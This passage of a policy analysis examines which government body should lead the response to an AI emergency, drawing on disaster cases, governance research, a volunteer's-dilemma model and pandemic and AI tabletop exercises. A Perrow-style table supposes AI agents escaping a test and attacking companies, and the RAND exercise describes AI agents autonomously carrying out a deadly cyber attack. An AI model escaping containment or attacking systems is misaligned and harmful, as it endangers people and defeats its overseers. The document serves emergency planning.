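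The government gave a less consistent message about the ransom. The FBI discourages victims from paying, but Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cyber official, said the company normally decides whether to pay. By then Colonial had already paid about $4.4 million. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told senators that he had made the decision. The Justice Department recovered about half of the money.

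No single public inquiry examined the whole response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, so the evidence comes mostly from congressional hearings. That evidence is more useful for establishing who called whom than for judging whether a different lead agency would have shortened the shutdown. Within three weeks of the attack, the TSA ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. Congress passed CIRCIA, a broader reporting law, the following year.

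### How disputes over the lead cause harm

These cases are a biased sample because inquiries usually follow failures, and nobody commissions a report when a deputy minister settles a disagreement by phone. Investigators also know how an emergency ended, which can make an ambiguous rule look more important than it seemed to the people using it. Some inquiries were also political. Members of Congress were unlikely to conclude that their own laws had caused the trouble in Louisiana. The Mississippi and Bradford & Bingley cases partly correct for the bias, because officials faced similar pressures with a better result. But two comparisons are too few to measure how often an unclear lead does serious harm.

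The mechanisms in the table often occurred together. In Louisiana, the rule was unclear, the state government was untrained, senior officials ignored the plan and the lead lacked the power to give orders, so investigators could not tell how much damage each problem caused.

| Mechanism | Where it happened | How far it carries over to an AI shock | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Katrina's two coordinators, Northern Rock's three authorities, and the Wuhan evacuees | A long way. PPD-41 divides the lead by task, and nobody has the job of explaining why a model acted without instruction. | Officials in 2005 and 2007 knew that they faced a hurricane and a failing bank. In an AI shock, even a clear rule may not help if it depends on an unknown cause. |
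| Rule unknown to staff | Louisiana, where consultants taught unified command during the disaster | A long way for hospitals and local authorities, whose plans rarely cover a fault in a shared model. | The decision to restore the old version may involve a few dozen engineers and officials, who are easier to train than a whole state's emergency workers. |
| Rule ignored from above | Brown's appointment, the sand barriers in Louisiana, and the switch to FEMA days after a plan had named another lead | Partly. A president could put anybody in charge of an AI response, and cabinet members have already contradicted each other in public about AI's part in the 2026 outages. | Oil on beaches and flooded streets drew politicians in. Wrong doses in scattered hospitals may attract too little attention from senior officials at first. |
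| Lead without powers | Katrina's Principal Federal Official, and the Treasury during the search for Northern Rock's buyer. At Deepwater Horizon, the Coast Guard had the powers but BP had the equipment and knowledge. | Most closely of all. The supplier controls the model, and officials may know too little to question its advice. | A supplier may be able to restore an old version within hours, so a request could be enough. Nobody could close BP's well that quickly. |
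| Lead changed in mid-crisis | The move to FEMA in 2020, and the merger of the coordinators' jobs after Katrina | A long way. Evidence of an intruder could shift the lead from health officials to security agencies while patients are still at risk. | FEMA's takeover came weeks into the emergency. An AI hand-over might happen on the first day, and the new lead might be unable to share what it knows with hospitals. |

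## Does a single commander work better than a network of agencies?

After Katrina, Alabama's emergency chief complained that Louisiana had two people in charge. Disaster researchers have argued for decades about whether having a single commander is the right remedy. Many think that a network always does the work in a large emergency, meaning separate organisations that cooperate although none of them controls the others, and that naming one of them commander changes less than politicians expect.

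### The case for one commander

The main American version of central command is the Incident Command System (ICS). It began in the 1970s as a way to fight forest fires, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*. Fire services in California had been arriving at the same fires with different radio frequencies, job titles and chains of command.

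Under ICS, one incident commander sets the objectives. Sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance work under the commander. Each responder reports to one supervisor, and each supervisor directs only a handful of people. The staff write a plan for the next shift, carry it out and then write another. The structure can grow from one fire engine to thousands of people without a redesign.

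The argument for a single commander is strongest when orders have to be fast and consistent. If two fire chiefs direct crews on the same hillside, one may start a controlled burn below the other's crew. Accountability is another argument for a single commander. *Managing Disaster* (Moore, 2006), an article for police officers, describes a single commander who is responsible for identifying and achieving all the strategic goals and for making responders from every level of government work as a team. The Department of Homeland Security required all levels of government to use the Incident Command System (ICS) in emergencies.

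The Incident Command System (ICS) combines a hierarchy under a commander with shared practices such as common vocabulary, joint planning and liaison officers. Agencies can adopt the practices without the hierarchy, which matters in an AI emergency because no agency is likely to have command over the model's supplier.

### The case for networks

The sociologist Russell Dynes (1995), in *Preparedness Planning*, lists the "military model" among several inadequate models of emergency planning. Planners borrowed it from the armed forces, and it treats an emergency as chaos that command and control can put right. Dynes pointed out that the local community provides the people and materials for the response. Disaster researchers have also generally found that victims rarely panic and that existing organisations keep working, so a plan should help those organisations cooperate instead of replacing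 them. In the invented emergency, the pharmacists who catch the wrong doses have started the response before any commander knows about it.

In *Crisis Management in Hindsight* (2007), a paper about Katrina, the public administration scholar Louise Comfort argued that officials have to recognise a danger before they can communicate, coordinate or control anything, and that control then depends on many organisations sharing an up-to-date picture of events. William Waugh and Gregory Streib, in *Collaboration and Leadership for Effective Emergency Management* (2006), criticised the new Department of Homeland Security for imposing command and control on a profession with a collaborative culture. Charities, volunteers and companies carry out much of the American response to disasters, and they do not have to obey federal officials.

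These arguments describe well how responders find and help victims. They are less useful when two agencies fully understand the situation but want opposite things. For example, a medicines regulator and a bank supervisor could agree on every fact about a faulty model but disagree about whether to switch it off immediately, and someone would then have to decide.

### Do crises centralise power anyway?

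Driskell and Salas found in an experiment that people of both high and low status paid more attention to information from others when under stress. This is evidence against the claim that stress pushes decisions to the top of an organisation, which they called one of the most frequently cited propositions in research on organisations. Many people believe that this claim settles the argument.

*Crisis Decision-Making*, a 1993 essay by Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin, reprinted in Boin's collection *Crisis Management* (2008), examines how decisions were made in real crises. It accepts that governments often centralise, especially in international confrontations, but describes seven other patterns. Sometimes central decision-makers give up some control. After an explosion damaged the Apollo 13 spacecraft, flight managers gradually gave the astronauts a larger part in the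 decisions. In the early 1980s, Dutch police commanders facing riots urgently needed reinforcements. The rules required them to send requests through the mayor and the provincial governor, with consultation of the Home Office, but the commanders phoned each other and obtained permission afterwards.

A strict hierarchy can also stall a response. At the Heysel stadium in Brussels in 1985, fighting between football supporters set off a panic in which 39 people died. Nobody disputed who led the police in that part of the stadium. Several junior officers saw how serious the confrontation was becoming as it escalated over 25 minutes, but they had no specific orders and could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not let them contact anyone above him.

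Two of the other patterns resemble the overlaps and stalls that result when it is unclear which agency leads. In "bureau-politics", agencies compete during a crisis because their reputations and later budgets depend on how they look. In "strategic evasion", an agency that expects to fail insists that others are mainly responsible.

't Hart and colleagues proposed that how an organisation responds to a crisis depends on how little time people think they have, whether they work at the top or on the front line, and how rigid the organisation was beforehand. When time is very short, the leaders of a rigid organisation try to centralise further while its front line freezes. In a flexible organisation, the front line improvises, and the leaders either allow it or look for a way out. Agencies put rivalries aside when they have minutes or hours, and resume them as the urgency fades. In the invented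 emergency, officials might therefore cooperate better at hour 6 than at hour 72, when they start to think about the inquiry.

The essay offers these as hypotheses for others to test. Its cases were chosen as departures from the usual pattern, so they show that crises don't always centralise power but not how often exceptions occur. Improvisation doesn't always help. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Bhopal chemical works improvised without reducing the harm.

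### What researchers found when agencies used ICS

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search-and-rescue teams. They concluded that ICS suits a range of emergency work. It did best when its users already formed a community, the task was routine for them, and few strangers had to be integrated during the response. They wrote that extending it to every phase of every disaster, as the federal government was doing, "probably will not succeed as intended".

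The search-and-rescue teams were an easy test, since they train together for a narrow job. They don't do recovery or rebuilding, so Buck and colleagues were extrapolating when they judged that work. But the conditions the study identified are a useful checklist. A group of hospital regulators, bank supervisors, cyber specialists and engineers from an AI company would meet none of those conditions on the first night of an AI emergency.

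*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2008) compares several uses of ICS, from California wildfires to the Pentagon attack of 2001 and Katrina. Each response had a formal hierarchy but still behaved partly like a network. Members shared authority or fought over it, coordination was harder with more members, and trust achieved much of what formal control could not. The cases differ in size, cause and the responders' experience, so they cannot isolate the effect of command. They do help explain why Mississippi managed better than Louisiana under the same federal plan, because Mississippi's officials knew each other before the storm.

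Responders can also see a fire or a collapsed building, whereas in an epidemic they must first find out what is happening. The IBM Center's report is a case study of how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adapted ICS for such "knowledge-based" crises. An AI shock of unknown cause would be one of these. The engineer who finds the fault may be the most junior person on the call, and a commander who controls the flow of information too tightly might learn of it late.

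Recent studies address narrower questions. *Pathways of representation in network governance* (2022) used interviews, case studies and official incident reports from ten of the most jurisdictionally complex American wildfires of 2017 to examine which structures represented diverse interests and which made affected parties feel heard. That matters for legitimacy, but a response can make people feel heard and still fail to protect them. Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, set up three-person teams to test whether power in a crisis moves to the leader or to the expert. This matters in an AI emergency because the expert may work for the supplier, while the leader works for the government. Neither study compares responses to the same kind of emergency with and without a single commander, so whether a single commander works better remains an open question.

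### Which networks need a lead?

*Modes of Network Governance* (2007), by Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis, replaces the choice between command and network with a choice among three ways of running a network. In shared governance, the members make decisions together. In the second form, one member leads. In the third, a separate body runs the network but provides none of its services. Provan and Kenis propose that each form works under different conditions. The last column below applies those conditions to the invented emergency.

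| Condition | Shared governance | One member leads | Separate body | The invented emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust among members | Widespread | Low, and centred on the lead | Moderate | Low between security agencies, health officials and the supplier |
| Number of members | Few, ideally under six to eight | Moderate | Moderate to many | More than eight by hour 6 |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high | Moderately low, since everyone wants a working model but on different terms |
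| Need for skills that serve the whole network | Low | Moderate | High | High, since someone has to match reports from every sector and deal with the supplier |

Shared governance fits the emergency badly in every row of the table, yet the American cyber coordination group, which has several leads and no commander, is closer to shared governance than to the other forms. Low trust and weak agreement favor having one member take the lead, while the number of members and the need for special skills favor a separate body.

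A lead organisation makes the network more efficient, but other members may lose commitment, and the lead may put its own needs first. If the health department led, banks might reasonably worry that nobody was considering the harm from late wages. Shared governance keeps members involved and adapts more easily. A separate body that runs the network balances the two approaches, but members may come to see it as another bureaucracy.

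The paper does not test its ideas against data, and many of its examples are networks that last for years, such as mental health services and groups of firms. Members of those networks have time to build trust or to change how they are governed if the arrangement isn't working. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a recent review of empirical papers that build on the paper, found that researchers had widely adopted its vocabulary. The review also called for more testing of when, how and why to use structures of authority, the question most relevant to a president or prime minister.

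### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems seem to need both central control and local judgement. He asked how tightly a system's parts are coupled and how complex their interactions are. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. When interactions are complex, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators may not be able to see.

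A tightly coupled system needs firm central control because there is no time to consult, but a complex one needs people on the spot who are free to investigate, since nobody at the centre can foresee what they will find. Perrow's example of a system with both properties was a nuclear power plant, whose operators have to follow orders at once and also work out for themselves what is wrong. He thought no organisation could do both well.

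AI shocks differ on both questions.

| AI shock | Tightly coupled? | Complex? | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's diagnostic tool misreads scans | No, doctors can check the scans | Partly | Local staff, with the device regulator |
| A supplier withdraws a model from everyone for a known reason | Yes | No | One timetable from the centre |
| Someone releases a pathogen made with a chatbot's help | Less so, because it usually spreads over days or weeks | Yes | Health experts with room to use their judgement |
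| A faulty update to a shared model causes errors in several sectors | Yes | Yes | Both, which is the dilemma |
| Agents escape a test and attack other companies | Yes | Yes | Both, which is the dilemma |

Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini studied organisations that rarely have serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These ran as ordinary hierarchies in quiet periods, but when work intensified, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Carrier crews practise this constantly, and officials who meet for the first time after a model has failed could not expect to do it without similar practice.

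Coupling is also partly a design choice. A supplier that sends an update to a small share of its customers first, and keeps the old version ready, gives everyone time to notice a fault. Hospitals that can still prescribe on paper add more slack. Such measures would move the faulty update closer to the third row, where experts have time to investigate. If coupling stays tight, officials can still let one person decide which version of the model runs and when, and leave treatment decisions to hospitals.

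### When does another agency help?

The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping agencies in a 1969 essay. Engineers build backup parts into aircraft because two independent parts rarely fail together, and he argued that duplication could make government more reliable in the same way.

Suppose any one of n agencies could raise the alarm about a faulty model, and each does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that they all fail to do so is 0.2^n, which is 20 per cent for one agency, 4 per cent for two and 0.03 per cent for five.

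This assumes that every agency tries. Suppose instead that each would rather another acted. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. If anyone raises the alarm, every agency gains a benefit b, but each agency that raises it also suffers a smaller loss c, such as blame if the alarm turns out to be false. The agencies are all alike and choose at the same time without talking to each other. Let q be the probability that any one agency stays silent.

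- An agency that acts receives b − c for certain.
- An agency that stays silent receives b unless the other n − 1 agencies are all silent too. Its expected gain is b × (1 − q^(n−1)).

If acting paid better, every agency would act, and then each would do better by letting the others do it. If silence paid better, nobody would act, and then each would do better by acting. So when all the agencies behave alike, the pattern is stable only if the two options pay the same:

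b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). All n agencies stay silent with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table assumes the cost is one-fifth of the benefit, so c/b = 0.2.

| Agencies | If each tries: nobody acts | If each tries: two or more act | If each prefers to wait: chance that a given agency acts | If each prefers to wait: nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
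| 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 64% | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 90% | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 99% | 33% | 13% |

In the dilemma, a single agency always acts because it has no other agency to wait for. With two agencies, the models give the same result because a cost ratio of 0.2 makes each agency act 80 per cent of the time. With five, a group whose members prefer to wait is about 400 times as likely to do nothing as a group in which every agency tries. As the waiting group grows, the chance that no agency acts rises towards 20 per cent.

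Landau's argument leaves out the risk of overlap, shown in the third column. Several agencies can report the same wrong doses without doing harm, and their reports may help someone see the pattern. But overlap occurs when several agencies give the supplier different instructions, and with five active agencies, at least two will almost certainly act. Redundancy is therefore valuable for noticing and reporting a failure but risky for deciding when to restore the old version.

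Both models simplify. Agencies that rely on the same faulty AI tool, or wait for the same supplier to report, do not fail independently. If one shared problem has a 5 per cent chance of making them all fail, adding agencies cannot bring the risk below 5 per cent. Real agencies can also phone each other, which may resolve the dilemma in a minute. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) tested the volunteer's dilemma in a laboratory. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but it did not become more common for nobody to volunteer. The 13 per cent figure is better read as an illustration of why officials wait than as a forecast.

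Naming a lead removes the reason to wait for another agency to act, but it brings back the 20 per cent risk that a single agency fails because it is overloaded, misinformed or short of staff. A named backup, with instructions to act if the lead has not done so within an hour, would cut that risk to 4 per cent if the two fail independently. The backup would have no reason to wait beyond the hour, since it would know that no other agency was going to act.

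## Should governments create a dedicated AI emergency body?

Naming a lead and a backup helps only if both can do the job, and none of the agencies described so far was set up to run the response when one AI model fails in several sectors. Governments could rely on those agencies anyway, appoint a coordinator in the president's or prime minister's office, set up a standing AI crisis unit inside an emergency or cyber agency, or create a new agency or ministry with its own legal powers.

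### Leaving AI to the existing agencies

Under this design, each agency keeps its current sector or task, so none loses authority and the government doesn't have to create a new body. The Trump administration prefers this approach, at least for regulation. Its National Policy Framework for AI, published in March 2026, asked Congress to rely on existing agencies for oversight, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). The Super Intelligence Force has since added a layer of coordination.

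The order against Anthropic in June showed how this design can fail. The Commerce Secretary signed it, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI, Commerce's own AI standards centre, seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, with little effect on the result. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Commerce was already fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge a month before the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants the government to have an option between those extremes.

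Defenders of existing agencies can answer that the government is short of people, and that reorganising it doesn't add any. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary from October, argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. CISA's staff losses support this argument, but the June episode complicates it because Commerce did have experts. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. Hiring more experts for CAISI would not have created that obligation.

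### A coordinator beside the president or prime minister

A coordinator controls meetings, information and access to the head of government. The post mostly displaces whoever ran those meetings before, such as the National Security Council's staff or the Cabinet Office. A president can fill it in a day.

Barack Obama appointed an Ebola coordinator in October 2014, just over two weeks after doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States. He chose Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents. Critics complained that Klain had no medical training, but his task was to get the health department, the Pentagon and others to work to one plan while they kept their own powers. In December Congress approved about $5.4 billion of the $6.2 billion Obama had requested for the Ebola response, and Klain left in February 2015. It is hard to say how much he contributed, because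 doctors found only one more case in the country after his appointment and hospitals had already been tightening their procedures.

Keeping such an office running has been harder than opening one. After Ebola, the National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security, then merged it into another directorate in 2018. The official who ran the merged team later argued that the merger had made it stronger. Congress tried to make the next version more durable by writing it into law. The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy opened in 2023 under a retired Air Force general, Paul Friedrichs. In 2024 it helped coordinate the response to bird flu in dairy cattle, in which the agriculture department handled the herds and the health department handled the farm workers. In 2025 the new administration left the office almost unstaffed, although the law still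 required it.

Representative Tom Barrett, a Republican, wants to write an AI version into law. His bill of 9 October 2026 would create a cabinet-level White House office to coordinate AI policy and monitor threats, according to MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office*. Its head would testify regularly to Congress, an advantage over most White House advisers. But the head and five deputies would all need Senate confirmation, and CISA shows how long one confirmation can take. Barrett modelled the office on that of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not command their daily operations. Such a coordinator could have summoned Commerce, the Treasury and CISA to a meeting in June, but the president would have had to settle any remaining disagreement.

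Japan's 2025 AI law made the prime minister chair of the country's main AI body, which includes every cabinet minister. In South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the president chairs the main AI committee. Both bodies plan AI policy, but neither law puts them in charge of an emergency. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 to test models and advise regulators, so a live incident there would still go to the cyber coordinator or the affected agency.

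### A standing unit inside an existing agency

This unit would be small and permanent. It would run a 24-hour phone line, match reports from different sectors, employ engineers who understand the leading models, and rehearse with the suppliers. It would control information and procedures but have no authority over other agencies. It would take over some of CISA's work on cross-sector dependencies, or some of CAISI's contact with companies. A year would probably be enough to set it up, because a host agency already has offices, lawyers and security clearances.

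A host department may have other priorities, as happened after Congress moved the independent FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. FEMA's director became an under secretary, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency*, a textbook chapter. The department focused mainly on terrorism, and Heritage Foundation's *Unfinished Business at FEMA* says FEMA was largely on the sidelines until Hurricane Katrina. The House inquiry, *A Failure of Initiative*, pointed to the separation of FEMA's preparedness work from its response work. It also found that the agency had lost many of its top disaster specialists since 2002 and could not send enough qualified people to the Gulf Coast. Two weeks before the storm, Homeland Security officials were presenting their latest reorganisation to state emergency directors at a conference Heritage calls contentious. Congress returned the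 preparedness role to FEMA in 2006.

Being inside a large department also had benefits. When Congress considered moving FEMA out in 2009, the department's inspector general advised against it. Government Executive's *Moving FEMA out of Homeland Security could pose risks* (2009) reported that FEMA and the Coast Guard held 13 joint exercises in the three years before the merger and 59 in the three years after. After hurricanes Gustav and Ike in 2008, the department's airport security agency sent 366 employees to help distribute supplies at 20 sites. Nextgov's *IG* (2009) reported that the inspector general admitted things had not gone perfectly but did not think this justified another major reorganisation.

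Funding that followed the 2001 attacks probably paid for some of the extra exercises. An AI unit would also gain less from the other agencies in its department than FEMA did. The Coast Guard can help FEMA by rescuing people from roofs, but the regulators an AI unit would need most, those for hospitals and banks, are in other departments.

The AI institutes are the nearest thing to a dedicated AI emergency body today. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own safety institute into CAISI that June. Both institutes moved towards security work, but neither gained the power to command an emergency response. The Commerce Department's announcement, which Texas Border Business reprinted, made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing under voluntary agreements, which would at least give a supplier someone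 to call. The White House has controlled CAISI closely. According to Transformer, the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

The British institute has no power to give orders either, yet it seems to have more influence. It is much better funded than CAISI and has more than three times its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In safety reports on their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none. Companies choose what to include in these reports, so the comparison is imperfect, but a unit with money and access to the prime minister looks better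 placed to be heard in a crisis.

Members of Congress have proposed strengthening CAISI. A House bill would put the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to about $20 million, and a broader draft would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of its parent institute. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of energy, war or state as hosts, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A similar conflict caused problems before the Deepwater Horizon spill, when one federal agency both collected oil royalties and policed drilling safety. The government broke up the agency afterwards.

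Moving the unit into the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would create different problems. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the risks are real and expects security agencies to take more control of AI whatever anyone says. But he warns that, without limits, this could leave the technology with the intelligence community or "capricious political appointees". The Pentagon might also build advanced AI itself, which would make it a poor judge of when to switch such a system off. An amendment proposed in Congress in June asked for a study of a secret Pentagon-led project to develop advanced AI, including its chain of command and emergency plans (House Rules Committee, 2026).

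### A new agency or ministry

A new body could have authority over the supplier, which every other design lacks. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2026 for a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. The department would coordinate federal policy and collect reports of AI-related cyber incidents from other agencies, according to PRIA's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office list duplicated AI rules within 180 days of enactment, so Congress would vote to create the department before learning how much it overlapped with others.

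The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September is far stronger. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and obtain approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the department would monitor models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The department could therefore deal with the company that supplied the AI in an emergency, but the summary gives it no role in organising help for hospitals or banks. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

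The economist Yerbol Orynbayev, a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, proposes a similar design for different reasons. Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, worries that one more incident like the Hugging Face attack could drive investors out of the companies that American growth now depends on. He thinks a single AI czar cannot prevent that, and wants a fully staffed department with agencies that audit and fine companies. More inspectors might well reduce the number of incidents, but his argument is weaker on what happens during one, because he does not discuss how the new department would share the work with CISA or the health department.

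The Department of Homeland Security is the best evidence on how quickly a government can get a new body working well. It combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees, and the GAO rated the merger high risk from the start. Four years later, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007) noted that successfully transforming a large organisation can take at least five to seven years. The department had two secretaries and three deputy secretaries in its first two years, according to Government Executive (2005). GAO's later *DHS Management* found that the department had made improvements but still had considerable work to do on its management.

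An AI department would be a small fraction of that size and would merge far less, so it should take less time. Britain opened its AI institute within months in 2023, but the institute needed no legislation because it had no powers over companies. A department that licenses models would need a law and regulations, and probably a few lawsuits before the extent of its powers was clear. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, this delay would also lengthen the pause on advanced AI, which lasts until the department has its rules in place.

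Any such law would also have to get through Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the Congress that meets in January 2027. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting to Congress, could attract that many votes.

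Even with a law, a new department could be slow to withdraw a faulty model it had approved, because doing so would mean admitting a mistake. American aviation regulators, who had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, grounded it in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash and later than most of their foreign counterparts.

Governments can also abolish ministries. Britain closed its technology department in the July 2026 reshuffle, according to press reports collected in byoviral's *AI minister role boosted but tech department axed in Burnham shake-up* (2026). Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reported that the same reshuffle brought the minister for AI into the cabinet for the first time.

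### Applying the same tests

| Test | Existing agencies | Coordinator | Standing unit | New agency or ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity on day one | Good if one sector is affected, poor if several are | Good if the appointment predates the emergency | Clear whom to call, less clear who decides | Good once it is established, poor while it is being built |
| Technical skill | Strong on hospitals and banks, thin on models | Borrowed from others | Good, if it can hire and keep engineers | Potentially the best, after several years |
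| Legal power | Strong over users of AI, weak over suppliers | None beyond the president's or prime minister's own | Only what the host agency has | Whatever the legislature grants |
| Independence from the companies | Varies by sector | Weak if the same person also promotes the industry | Moderate, since it relies on voluntary cooperation | Strong on paper, though it would regulate a few very rich firms |
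| Idle cost between emergencies | Almost none | Low, but the office tends to wither | Modest | High, unless it also licenses models |

A standing unit would cost about $15 million a year even without an emergency, assuming 60 staff at $250,000 each. That is about what CAISI receives this year, including a loan. Ten of the staff would cover two duty posts around the clock, since each post takes about five people once holidays and sick leave are counted. The other 50 would be engineers, sector specialists and planners. Keeping good engineers occupied through years when nothing goes wrong would be a harder problem than the cost, which is a reason to have them test models and run exercises the rest of the time.

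A standing unit looks like the best choice for an emergency in the next two or three years, provided that someone close to the head of government can settle the disputes it escalates. Legislators could give an existing body the power to order a repair without creating a new department. The case for a department becomes much stronger if governments decide to approve models before release, because the department would then have daily work and a permanent staff who knew the suppliers well.

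In the hypothetical emergency, the unit would be most useful in the first six hours. Its duty officer would take the call about wrong doses, see that a bank had reported blocked payments an hour earlier, and ask the supplier what had changed overnight. The unit could not settle the dispute between the health department and the bank supervisor over when to restore the old version, so it would have to refer that decision to someone with the authority to make it.

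## How can the lead be settled before an emergency?

Whichever body a government relies on in an AI emergency, officials need to know beforehand who leads first, who settles disagreements and when the lead changes. Written rules on these points often conflict, and officials may not notice until they try to follow them. Exercises are an inexpensive way to find these conflicts before an emergency.

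### Confusion in pandemic exercises

In August 2019 the US health department (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a new bird flu spread from person to person across the country. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the National Security Council took part. Federal plans named HHS as lead agency, and senior officials had confirmed this in an earlier exercise. But according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), some officials thought HHS led the whole federal response, while others thought it led only on health and FEMA managed the wider consequences.

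Participants followed the narrower interpretation and had trouble coordinating. The health department and FEMA both sent briefings to the National Security Council, so people were unsure which were official. The two agencies also kept their information in different computer systems. On the third day, officials from 24 agencies met online and still did not know which of the two was the lead, or which would give them tasks.

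The rules conflicted. A 2003 directive made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating federal operations, but a 2016 directive let another department lead the response to an unusual threat. The 2016 directive gave that department no way to assign work to other agencies or pay them for it, the way FEMA can in a declared disaster.

The department recommended clearer rules, but its report was dated January 2020, the month its agencies disagreed about the evacuees from Wuhan. Officials had practised sharing the lead, but the full transfer to FEMA that March was new to them. FEMA later acknowledged that existing plans had not accounted for it leading a pandemic response, and that this had affected its ability to coordinate.

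British local officials reported similar problems in 2025. According to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, seventeen local resilience forums that took part in a tabletop exercise called Solaris described "widespread and repeated uncertainty" about decisions and asked for clarity about which agencies lead.

The government then ran a much larger exercise, Pegasus. Over three days in September and October 2025, participants responded to the emergence, containment and mitigation of a fictional virus (Parallel Parliament, 2025). According to a Lords debate, 6,000 professionals took part in each phase (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Anderson, said the government had included ministers, devolved governments and local forums to establish "who was responsible for what and at what time". Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, said the forums now understood their roles better but lacked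 the money to keep the staff they had trained. His account is second-hand, and the full findings are not due until winter 2026, according to the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026).

Baroness Finn, a Conservative, objected that an exercise held on separate days with long breaks between them could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. Her point also applies to disputes over which agency leads. If 't Hart and colleagues are right that agencies put rivalries aside when time is short and resume them later, a one-day exercise would show agencies at their most cooperative.

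A clear lead agency also can't make up for a lack of capacity. After Cygnus, a 2016 British exercise for a flu pandemic, officials judged the command arrangements sound but the plans and resources inadequate for a severe pandemic, according to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report*.

### Exercises with AI scenarios

CISA ran two AI exercises in 2024. In June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated AI security incident at a Microsoft office. In September, a group worked through a simulated incident in the financial sector at the offices of the AI company Scale AI. CISA used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. Sharing information would help officials connect failures in different sectors, but it would not settle which agency leads.

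RAND's exercise came closer to the invented emergency. Smith and colleagues ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In each two-hour session, a facilitator played the national security adviser and the others advised the president. They first learned that a cyber attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack.

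Players wanted to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to contain the agents if the agents were acting alone. Those responses were incompatible, though some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The exercise did not test who should lead, because its format assigned everyone a role and made the facilitator the chair. Its most useful result for choosing a lead is the list of steps that players favoured whatever the cause of the emergency. A temporary lead could start on those steps immediately.

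### Five devices

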